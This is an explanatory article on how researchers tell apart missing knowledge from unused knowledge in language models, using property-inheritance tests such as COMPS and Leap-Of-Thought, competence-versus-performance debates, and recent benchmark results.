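# Having Knowledge and Using It in Language Models

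## What it means to know something and to use it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It takes in a great deal of information about the world as it learns, but it does not always apply a fact it holds when a question calls for it. *Acquired knowledge* is information that a model has taken from training and holds in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whether or not the model uses it in a given task. *Deployment* here means applying acquired knowledge to produce the right answer in a particular task, not releasing a product. Linguists and psychologists make a similar distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone shows of that ability on a given occasion.

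Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a robin a bird?" and yes to "Do birds have air sacs?", but no to "Do robins have air sacs?" The three answers do not fit together, and they leave open at least four explanations:

- The model never learned one of the facts. Its yes about birds and air sacs was a guess, or a leaning towards yes on any question.
- It learned both facts, but the question about robins did not retrieve one of them.
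- It retrieved both facts and failed to combine them.
- It combined them and computed the right answer, which then got lost on the way to the output.

A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which of these happened. More training text about bird anatomy may help if the model lacks a fact, but it does little if the model already has both. If the model fails to retrieve a fact, rewording the question may be enough. If it fails to combine the facts, having it write out the steps may help. If the answer is lost at the output, a clearer request or a reminder near the end of the question may be enough.

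### From question to answer

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones and mixes in information from other tokens. The list that a layer computes for one token is a *hidden state*. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, and the hidden states last only for that computation. A fact from training is therefore stored in the weights and can affect an answer only by changing the hidden states.

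From the last hidden state the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z* stands for a token's logit, then

p(token) = exp(*z* of that token) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens.

The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

An experimenter can grade the answer a model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) use the probabilities in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and count anything above 0.5 as a yes. Logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "No", for example, give about 0.38, which counts as a no. This method always produces a yes or no, even when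 the model would have written something else, as in one of their four models, where "Yes" and "No" were not the most likely next tokens.

The text that someone gives a model is a *prompt*. It may contain only the question, or it may begin with a few worked examples, which are similar questions with their answers filled in. Worked examples don't change the model's weights, but they show what sort of answer is expected, so they can remove errors that come from misreading the task. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and many recent models do so by default. Each written step becomes part of the text that the model processes next, so once the model has written "a robin is a bird", it no longer has to retrieve that fact.

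### Telling the four causes apart

The two cases that are hardest to tell apart from a model's answers are a fact it never learned and a fact it learned but cannot retrieve, since both produce the same wrong answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates them by varying how much help the question gives. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. A model counts as having *encoded* a fact if it can supply the missing name or date when given the original passage up to that point. It counts as *knowing* the fact only if it also answers four plain questions, with two wordings for each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" To pass a question, a model had to be right in more than half of its gradable responses.

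By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success out of two tasks but as "known" only after four out of four. The reverse questions are better evidence of a retrieval problem, because models answered them less well than the direct ones but did no worse at picking the right answer from a list of options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that missing facts call for larger models or more training data, and unretrieved ones for further training or more computation when answering.

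Changing the language of a question is a similar test. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares questions about regional facts in the original language and in English translation. When 23 models as a group do no better than chance in both, the knowledge is most likely missing. When a model is right in English and wrong in the original, it has the fact, but either the fact is hard to reach from that language or the model reads the language poorly. Another test is whether a model can recognise a fact it failed to recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models did so in 37.8% of cases, though some of those successes will have been lucky guesses.

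One way to test whether a model can combine facts is to supply them in the prompt. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of Korean multiple-choice questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. In the easier questions, one rule is relevant, and the model has to judge whether the case meets its condition. In the harder ones, two or more rules compete for the same case. When the prompt included three relevant facts, seven of the eight models scored 83–100% on the easier questions but only 63–94% on the harder ones. Failure to retrieve the facts can explain little of the remaining error, since the model could read them in the prompt. Adding statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception, raised scores on the harder questions by a further 3 to 15 points.

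The size of the problem varies considerably between models. Thirty of the source questions had both an easier and a harder version. Without any help, the Korean model A.X K1 scored 51.7% on the easier versions and 21.7% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had got wrong, so the error rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

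A model can compute an answer and then lose it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) induces this failure with prompts that give one key a value ("apple", say), add filler, give a second key another value, add more filler, and then ask for the first key's value. Small models often named the wrong value. When Qwen2.5-3B made this error, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from hidden states, recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

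Karim and colleagues distinguish these errors from cases in which the model names no value at all, which they attribute to a failure to follow the question's format. They corrected wrong values by repeating the right one close to the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 correct answers out of 400 to 399. Repeating the value also gives the model fresh evidence, so the probe result, rather than this improvement, suggests that the information was there all along. The values also came from the prompt, not from training. The experiment establishes that this kind of loss happens in small models on artificial tasks, but not how often it happens with a fact like the one about the robin.

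The four causes also occur together. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark of simply worded questions that require a model to cover a whole set of facts and reason over it, finds failures at several stages between knowledge and answer. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* reports that when a model failed to apply knowledge, it could neither recall nor recognise the associated facts in 29.1% of cases, and could recall all of them in only 13.3%. Many apparent failures of application are therefore at least partly failures of knowledge, so a test of deployment must first check that the model has the knowledge.

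### Robins, birds and penguins

A *taxonomy* is a hierarchy of categories, such as robin, bird, animal. A category is a *hypernym* of those below it and a *hyponym* of those above it, so bird is a hypernym of robin and a hyponym of animal. *Property inheritance* is the inference that members of a category have a property because the category has it. People rely on it constantly. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, imagine a friend who has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog. People can infer that it breathes and has four legs without being told.

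The psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed in 1969 that human memory contains something like a hierarchy. Links join robin to bird and bird to animal, and memory stores each property once, at the highest level where it applies. "Breathes" is stored with animal, so robin, bird and fish do not each need a copy. Exceptions, such as the flightlessness of penguins, are stored lower down. To confirm that a robin breathes, a person has to follow the links from robin to bird to animal, which should take time. Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged simple sentences true or false, and each additional level added about 75 milliseconds, according to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*.

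Other researchers could not always reproduce the delay, and a competing theory explained the same judgments without a stored hierarchy. In that theory, each concept is a set of features, and people decide whether a robin is an animal by comparing the features of the two concepts. Murphy and colleagues tested whether people build hierarchies under ideal conditions by teaching them invented categories with no everyday associations. The delay appeared in only one of four experiments, the one in which people had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. The researchers concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

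In experiments published in 1998, Steven Sloman found that people were readier to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. If they had simply looked up the category and applied the rule, they would have extended the property equally to both. Sloman concluded that people might be judging how similar the two categories in each inference are, without consulting a taxonomy. Jönsson and Hampton (2006) report in *The inverse conjunction fallacy* that he also found people judge the inference from all birds to all robins to be stronger than the one from all animals to all robins, though both are logically certain.

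People make a version of the robin mistake in other experiments too. *Generics as reflecting conceptual knowledge* (Hampton, 2012) describes one in which people judged chains of categories. In about 25% of the response patterns, they accepted each step but rejected the conclusion. Most participants agreed that a ski-lift chair is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but denied that a ski-lift chair is furniture. Jönsson and Hampton found that people accepted 72% of statements like "All sofas have backrests", but only 51% of narrower ones like "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests".

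A language model that extends a property from birds to robins may be using the fact that robins are birds, or may only be responding to how similar the words "robin" and "bird" are, so a right answer does not prove that it used the taxonomy. A model may also have the taxonomy and still give a wrong answer about penguins. An answer marked wrong may even be correct, since "birds can fly" is true as a generalisation but false of penguins.

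Taxonomies are still attractive to experimenters because they can test the relation and its consequence separately. They can ask whether a robin is a bird, and then ask what follows from it. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) first checks whether a model gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". If it does, it should also give "can fly" a higher probability in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" than in the same sentences with "penguin" in place of "robin". "Wug" is a made-up word, so the model cannot repeat something it has read about wugs. Rodriguez and colleagues instead invent the property, asking whether robins are daxable given that birds are daxable. This rules out remembered exceptions. They also measure how similar the two categories are, so they can compare the effects of similarity and taxonomy.

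Such items are also easy to make. Rodriguez and colleagues drew 2,016 category pairs from an existing dataset and put them into a template, whereas Kim and colleagues generated 1,964 candidate questions about professional and cultural knowledge, of which 287 passed their checks.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. They run behavioural tests, ask the same question in different formats, and train probes on hidden states. They also compare pairs of models that differ in one respect, alter hidden states during computation to see whether the answer changes, and train models from scratch on text whose facts they chose.

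## Whether language models have a competence distinct from their performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. It accounts for mistakes that people make in languages they know well. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may fail to understand "The dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", because working memory cannot hold all the parts at once. Someone who speaks only English also fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin, but in that case the cause is a lack of knowledge.

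These examples come from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), in which the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that anyone comparing people with machines should distinguish competence from performance, as psychologists who study infants and animals already do. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported things to fall, and may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly.

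A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. To compare machines with people fairly, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. In an experiment that gave people the machine's limits, they had to choose from an image classifier's list of labels, and they agreed more often than chance with its odd labels for meaningless patterns.

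### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction does not apply to language models: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". People who misread a sentence with clauses nested inside clauses often get it right when they have more time. Katzir gave GPT-3.5 such a sentence, told it to think longer, and got another wrong answer.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) take Katzir's point to be about determinism. A model's weights, its architecture and the preceding text determine the probabilities of the next word. The model computes those probabilities every time, and tiredness and distraction cannot interfere.

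A language model's computation is deterministic, but that does not settle whether its errors come from a lack of competence or a failure to use it. A pocket calculator with a working adding circuit and a broken display is also deterministic, and it shows the wrong sum every time. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models have a similar separation between working out an answer and producing it.

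Katzir's claim about time has held up less well. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that models often fail problems when they must answer at once but solve them after writing out intermediate steps. Katzir could reply that the written steps change the input, so the model is solving a new and easier problem. That reply does not work for Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can refine its hidden states many times before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same weights and prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of rounds.

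### What can hide an ability

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction applies to language models at all, a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance is the way it answers prompts. An experimenter can check directly whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. The prompt also requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions. In Hu and Levy's experiments, such reports were generally less accurate than the direct comparison.

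The proposal suits grammar better than facts. The probability of "Robins have air sacs" depends partly on how rare its words are and how often people write such sentences, so a low probability doesn't mean the model has the fact wrong. Experimenters can also read the answer to a prompt from probabilities, as Rodriguez and colleagues do with "Yes" and "No". So in practice the proposal separates two task formats, one of which makes fewer extra demands.

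Millière and Rathkopf offer a broader account. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This avoids the word "knowledge", which some critics would reserve for people. They then describe three kinds of factor that can hide a competence:

- *Auxiliary task demands* are what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In one study, people beat language models on nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
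- *Limits on computation* stop a model before it reaches the answer, as with the glow sticks.
- *Interference* occurs when one mechanism in a network disrupts another. Small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) first memorise answers and later form a general method. For a while the memorised answers still spoil the results on new sums, until further training removes them.

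Interference is the most direct answer to Katzir because it shows that a deterministic system can contain a correct method and still give a wrong answer. But these networks were small and did only one kind of sum, so they don't show that this happens often in a large language model.

### A definition, tried on the robin

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the definition they think most practitioners use, by which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples and how the program picks tokens. A model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another can therefore have the ability.

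This definition is too broad. If a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model will give the right answer without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call this "trying", but make no claim about the model's intentions. An output passes their behavioural test for trying if it changes when the tester alters something relevant to the task and stays the same when the alteration is irrelevant. For example, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model that follows the instruction to output 57 will still output 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add.

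To evaluate a model this way, testers ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard answers that were not attempts, and measure how often the rest are right. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model has the ability, though how reliable it must be depends on the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a consistent pattern across groups of similar questions, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a grading program that misreads the answer.

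One model said that robins are birds and that birds have air sacs, but denied that robins have air sacs. This one wrong answer doesn't show that the model is incapable of property inheritance. To find out, testers would need to ask about many categories and properties, and could use invented ones: "All birds are daxable. Are robins daxable?" The answer should change from yes to no if the premise becomes "No birds are daxable". With the original premise, the answer should still be yes if "penguins" replaces "robins", because penguins are birds too. A model that judges only by similarity may say no for penguins. Its yes for robins would then be correct, but would not come from inheritance.

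Now suppose the model says "no" to every question about robins' anatomy. Its "no" about air sacs was not an attempt either, so it doesn't count against the ability. If two worked examples then lead the model to answer correctly across many categories, and its answers pass the checks, it has the ability by this definition and had failed to use it earlier. Harding and Sharadin think worked examples help mainly by getting a model to try the right task, while written reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

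The definition has two weaknesses here. First, a model that judged by similarity nine times out of ten and inherited the property on the tenth would get a perfect score on the answers that remained. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few answers remain, and suggest also reporting how often a model tries. Second, the definition fits a general skill better than a single fact. Testing reliability requires many questions, and the only ones available for "a robin is a bird" are rewordings, a few contrasts such as "Is a robin a fish?", and questions about what follows from it.

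### Five criteria that can disagree

Researchers use several criteria for deciding whether a model has a piece of knowledge, and a model can meet some but not others. The table gives invented results for one model and one fact, that robins have air sacs.

| Criterion | Result | Does the model have the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one task format | "Robins have air sacs" is more probable than "Robins have gills" | Yes |
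| Success in every format | The model answers no to "Do robins have air sacs?" | No |
| Decodability from hidden states | A probe can tell animals with air sacs from animals without them, robins included | Yes |
| Causal use | Changing the hidden states that the probe reads does not affect the yes/no answer | No |
| Attainability with a little further training | After 50 training examples about other animals, the model answers yes about robins | Yes |

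Success in one format is weak evidence of knowledge. A model may prefer a true sentence about robins to one that says they have gills only because "gills" rarely appears near "robins" in its training text. Requiring success in every format is too strict, since it treats the other skills each format demands as part of the knowledge, and there is no complete list of formats to test. It is still a sensible standard for a developer who needs a dependable product.

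If information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, it is present there, but the model may never use it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about world models, which are internal representations of the world. In the weak sense, a language model has a world model if a probe can read the state of the world from its hidden states. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, affect what the language model does, and support generalisation to new situations.

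The best evidence that information matters to a model's answer is that it causally affects the answer. Researchers test for this by altering the model's hidden states, which is called an intervention. But if information counted as knowledge only when it affected the answer, a model could not have knowledge that it failed to use, which is the possibility in question. It makes more sense to look for an effect in another task, where the model succeeds.

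Harding and Sharadin say that further training gives indirect evidence if it takes very little computation compared with the original training. In the invented case, none of the 50 examples mentioned robins, so they could not have supplied the fact directly. But they may have taught the model to say yes more often. A tester could check this by asking about properties that robins lack.

The case that this model has unused knowledge is plausible but incomplete. It would be much stronger if the intervention that did not affect the model's yes/no answer did change its preference between "air sacs" and "gills". The model would then be using the same information in one format but not in the other.

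### When a failure counts

If competence is what a model can do under ideal conditions, a defender can always explain a failure by saying that the conditions were not ideal enough. For example, a defender could say that Nim might have learned to sign if he had been taught more gently. Firestone responds by ruling out particular excuses until few are left. In one study, nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. The researchers had ruled out poor vision as the cause, and the networks chose between the same two labels as people did. Ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone accepts that these networks lacked the ability.

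Researchers may disagree about which task demands excuse a model's failure. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They apply this definition to a dispute about letter-string analogies, which some models had solved as well as people. Two critics found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly. This defence works only if counting is conceptually independent of reasoning by analogy, which a critic can deny.

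In the robin example, combining the knowledge that robins are birds with a fact about air sacs is an auxiliary demand if the claim is only that the model knows robins are birds. If the claim is that the model can carry out property inheritance, combining the facts is the ability itself, and a failure to do so counts against that claim.

A claim that a model has knowledge it failed to use therefore needs evidence from outside the failed task. The researcher should also name the obstacle in advance and show that removing it raises the score without supplying the fact. A prompt that contains "a robin is a bird" can test whether the model can apply that fact, but not whether the model already knew it. The same help should do little for questions about facts the model cannot have learned, such as the anatomy of an invented animal. If scores on those questions rise too, the help is producing the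 right answers by itself.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a model that has a capacity but does not use it spontaneously from one whose internal representations are not connected to its choice of action. Better answers after a hint fit the first account, but they don't show whether the representations contribute to the choice. Testing that requires an intervention on the representations.

### Right answers from shortcuts

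The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability because it gives right answers. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Harding and Sharadin cite work that traced much of this success to simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote test items on which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT's scores fell. The word-overlap rule would also give the right answer to "Robins are birds. Birds have air sacs. Do robins have air sacs?", because the question repeats words from the premises.

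Millière and Rathkopf say that a system with a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot do a sum that is missing from the table. But memorising a single fact is an ordinary way to know it. A model that repeats "robins have air sacs" from its training text does know that robins have air sacs, though its answer is no evidence that it can infer this from what it knows about birds.

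Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because people would solve the problem differently. Similarity is an unusual case because people seem to rely on it too, as Sloman's experiments with robins and penguins suggest. It can give the right answer for most birds, but it fails for penguins, which are birds but look little like typical ones, and for bats, which have wings and fly but are not birds. If a model extends a new property of birds to penguins and not to bats, overall similarity poorly explains its answers.

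## Tests of property inheritance

A model needs two facts to work out that robins have air sacs: robins are birds, and birds have air sacs. A test can state one of these facts in the prompt and leave the model to supply the other from its training. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) states the property of the category, and COMPS (Misra and colleagues) states the link between the categories.

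### Leaving out the link

Talmor and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 30,906 short exercises. Each exercise listed statements and ended with a claim that the model had to label true or false. For the claim "A whale has a belly button", the statements included "A mammal has a belly button" and "A fish does not have a belly button", along with irrelevant ones. Half of the exercises left out the category facts, such as that a whale is a mammal and not a fish, so the model had to use its own knowledge to decide which statement applied. The test exercises used categories and properties absent from the training exercises.

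The model was right 65.2% of the time when given only the claim, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 99.7% of the time when the text contained both the property and the link, and 88.8% when the text left out the link.

To find out where the remaining errors came from, the researchers asked the model about the links by themselves. The model labelled 99.7% of the claims correctly when it had all the relevant links right, 70.0% when it had only some of them right, and 13.0% when it had them all wrong. The last score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was reasoning consistently from false premises. For example, if it takes a whale for a fish, it should conclude that a whale has no belly button. When the researchers added the correct links to the text wherever the model had them wrong, its score rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. Most of its errors had therefore come from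 missing knowledge rather than a failure to use knowledge.

The model might already have learned whether whales have belly buttons, so Talmor and colleagues repeated the test with invented properties such as being a "group-1". Overall accuracy was lower, at 76.9%. As before, it was high (95.0%) when the model's knowledge supported the right answer and low (7.1%) when it supported the wrong one.

These results come from a model trained on thousands of examples of this kind of inference. In an earlier attempt, every training example stated the link, and the model learned to answer "false" whenever the link was missing, so it did not use whatever it knew about whales and mammals. Another version of RoBERTa was not trained on the inference, but was trained separately to answer general yes/no questions and to reason from stated rules. It scored 79.1% without the link, up from 65.4% when given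 only the claim, so some ability to combine the two kinds of knowledge appeared without direct training.

Word association may account for part of the success. "Whale" and "mammal" often occur together, and a model could pick the statement about mammals for that reason alone. A simpler network that started from fixed word vectors, with no language-model training, reached 76.1%.

### Leaving out the property

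COMPS tests models without further training. Its facts come from a study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday concepts. The lists had large gaps. For example, people listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so earlier tests based on the lists could mark a model wrong for treating the others as able to breathe. Misra and colleagues used a version that covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, with the gaps filled by hand.

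From these facts they made 49,280 minimal pairs, each contrasting a concept that has a property with one that lacks it. They varied how similar the two concepts were. For "has striped patterns", they paired the zebra with the horse (its nearest neighbour in a taxonomy), the deer (which shares many of its properties), the giraffe (whose name appears in similar contexts) and the bat (picked at random).

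The first two steps of the test cover the base fact and the inference about a made-up animal. The third adds a second made-up animal as a distractor. The table shows one item at each step, with scores from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for the phrase "has hooves". The last column gives the average accuracy of all 22 models on animal items.

| Step | Text before "has hooves" | Score with the right choice | Score with the wrong choice | Average accuracy |
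|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base fact | A horse / A dog | −3.829 | −4.963 | 67.1% |
| Inheritance | A fep is a horse / dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.153 | −3.392 | 68.9% |
| Distractor before | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / wug | −2.919 | −2.895 | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / wug | −3.616 | −3.092 | 47.2% |

Each score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "has hooves" after the preceding text. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable phrase. GPT-J gave "has hooves" a score of −3.829 after "A horse" and −4.963 after "A dog", so it got the base fact right. It also passed the inheritance step, but it failed both distractor steps, the first by only 0.024.

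Both scores in a pair are for the same phrase, so the phrase's length and the rarity of its words don't favour either score. The test also doesn't require a yes-or-no answer, which removes the effect of any general bias towards "yes" or "no", a bias that worked examples can shift. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

On the base facts, models did much better when the two concepts had little in common. GPT-J scored 76% on its best set of similar pairs, while the weakest model scored 71% on random pairs. The researchers also used a stricter measure, counting a fact as right only if the model passed all four contrasts. Guessing would do this 6.25% of the time. GPT-J did best, with 53%. Models were better at category membership, such as "is a mammal", than at other properties. The highest score on the stricter measure was 71% for category membership and between 43% and 57% for other kinds of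 property.

### Right answers without the base fact

Average accuracy was slightly higher on inheritance than on the base facts, which is odd because a model that lacks the knowledge that horses have hooves has no basis for concluding that a fep has them. Misra and colleagues therefore looked at the items where a model had got the base fact wrong, and found that models still got 41.3% of the inheritance questions right.

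These successes are not evidence of inheritance, and guessing would have produced even more of them. They make up roughly a fifth of the right answers at the inheritance step, so the 68.9% overstates how often models inherited a property they knew.

Failure on a base item can also mislead, because a model might have knowledge of a fact that affects its scores only in a longer text. For example, GPT-J gave "has hooves" a higher score after "A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep" than after "A horse", perhaps because "therefore" makes a statement about properties more likely. Checking base facts is still useful, but it tests only one way of asking about them.

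The published averages also give a rough estimate of how much the base fact helped. Without a distractor, models got about 82% of inheritance items right when they had passed the base item and about 41% when they had failed it. Having the fact made little difference when the text mentioned a second animal as a distractor. The figures were about 61% and 56% with the distractor before the relevant sentence, and about 49% and 43% with it in between.

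### Distractors and proximity

Without a distractor, a model can pass the test by word association. In "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", the only familiar content words are "robin" and "fly", which are already associated. The distractor blocks this shortcut because both versions of the sentence then mention a robin and a penguin, so the model has to work out which made-up word is paired with which bird.

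Mentioning a second animal makes the test stricter, but it also requires the model to keep track of which name goes with which animal. A model might know that robins fly and be able to extend this to a wug, yet lose track of whether the wug was the robin or the penguin. This demand is auxiliary only if keeping track of names is not part of property inheritance. A critic could say that it is part of it, since an inference that fails when the text mentions another animal is of little use.

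Models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-J, did much worse when the distractor came between the relevant sentence and the conclusion, and the larger ones were affected more. On items where GPT-J had the base fact right, its accuracy was 26.2 points below chance, so it gave the property to the wrong animal about three times in four. Models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides, such as BERT, also did worse with distractors but showed no consistent effect of position.

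A result so far below chance cannot come from guessing and points to a rule such as "give the property to the animal mentioned last". A model that always followed this rule would score 100% when the distractor comes before the correct animal and 0% when it comes after. A good score in only one position is therefore weak evidence of property inheritance. The 22 models averaged 53.2% across the two positions.

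Knowledge of the base facts, measured by accuracy, increased with model size in every family except BERT. But among the left-to-right models, the larger ones were worse at using those facts when a distractor was nearby.

Misra and colleagues also gave smaller sets of 1,200 pairs per step to GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion weights. All the GPT-3 models scored below chance with the distractor in between. Three versions with further training, on code or on human demonstrations, scored around 91% without a distractor but showed no consistent improvement with one. The particular made-up words seem to have mattered little. When the researchers replaced "wug" and the others with random strings such as "kifosa", models made the same choice 80% of the time.

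### Adding worked examples

Andrew Lampinen, who gave models worked examples of nested sentences, objects to tests like this in general. Language models learn to imitate text by many people with different beliefs and purposes, and a sentence about wugs on its own gives little sign that a careful inference should follow. People would normally get instructions and practice first, as with the nested sentences. Misra and colleagues accept the criticism and add that nobody has established whether people themselves would resist the distractors.

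However, if the first animal is right in every worked example, a model can learn to pick the first animal and ignore the meaning. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) designed their study, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, to test for this. They gave 12 models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, up to six examples of the distractor step. In some sets of examples the first animal was always right, and in others the last one was. They then tested each model on items that fitted the pattern and items that broke it. A model that uses the meaning passes both kinds of item, while one that relies on position passes only those that fit.

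The examples shared no animals, properties or made-up words with the test items, so they could not have supplied the missing facts.

Without examples, the models averaged around chance on the original sentences, and adding instructions did not change this for models without instruction training. With examples, accuracy rose steadily to about the level of the models' base knowledge. It generally rose on the pattern-breaking items too, although Llama-2-13B and OLMo-7B sometimes relied on position when they had no instructions. This is good evidence that the models had both the facts and a way of applying them, but did not reliably show either without examples.

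Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the sentence to be scored with a question. They told the model, for example, that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, asked which of the two has a flat tail, and compared the probabilities of "wug" and "dax" as answers. Because the answer was now one of the two new words, a model could choose it by position alone. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B largely followed the position used in the examples, and they sometimes scored below chance on pattern-breaking items. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B sometimes relied on position but stayed above chance overall, close to the level of their base knowledge.

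Four of the 12 models had received instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. They did better, scoring consistently above chance on both versions of the task. But the instruction-trained OLMo-7B had a different fault, favouring the animal mentioned first even after examples in which the last one was always right. The instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B scored about the same however many examples it was given, so it may not have needed them to recognise the task.

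Lampinen was therefore right that the original test underestimated at least some models. The results also show that when examples raise a model's accuracy, researchers need to check whether the model is using a shortcut. If the test items had always followed the same pattern as the examples, several models would have seemed to master property inheritance when they had learned only where the answer appeared.

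### Results since 2025

Most of the recent COMPS scores come from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list COMPS among the tests that the organisers kept hidden until two weeks before the deadline. COMPS is also an official test for 2026, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

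These small models do poorly. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports overall COMPS scores of about 53–54% for models trained on 10 million words, including a winner of the 2025 competition, and 58–61% for models trained on 100 million. With the larger amounts of text, COMPS scores kept rising with model size after scores on a grammar test had levelled off. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that COMPS depends more than the grammar test on memorised facts, which larger models can store more of.

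With still less training text, scores fall to chance. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of recordings made in young children's homes. A GPT-2 model trained on the transcripts from all 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67.1% on a grammar test but only 50.5% on COMPS. A model that scores at chance probably lacks the facts, so its score doesn't show whether it can apply them.

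A single overall score doesn't distinguish between lacking a fact and failing to apply it. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reports separate results for knowing facts and applying them. Before training models on about 10 million words, Bylinina gave many words a starting vector computed from pictures of what they name, so "banana" began with some information about how bananas look. Compared with models that started from random vectors, accuracy rose by 1.37 points on base facts and 3.65 points on inheritance without a distractor, but barely changed on inheritance with a distractor.

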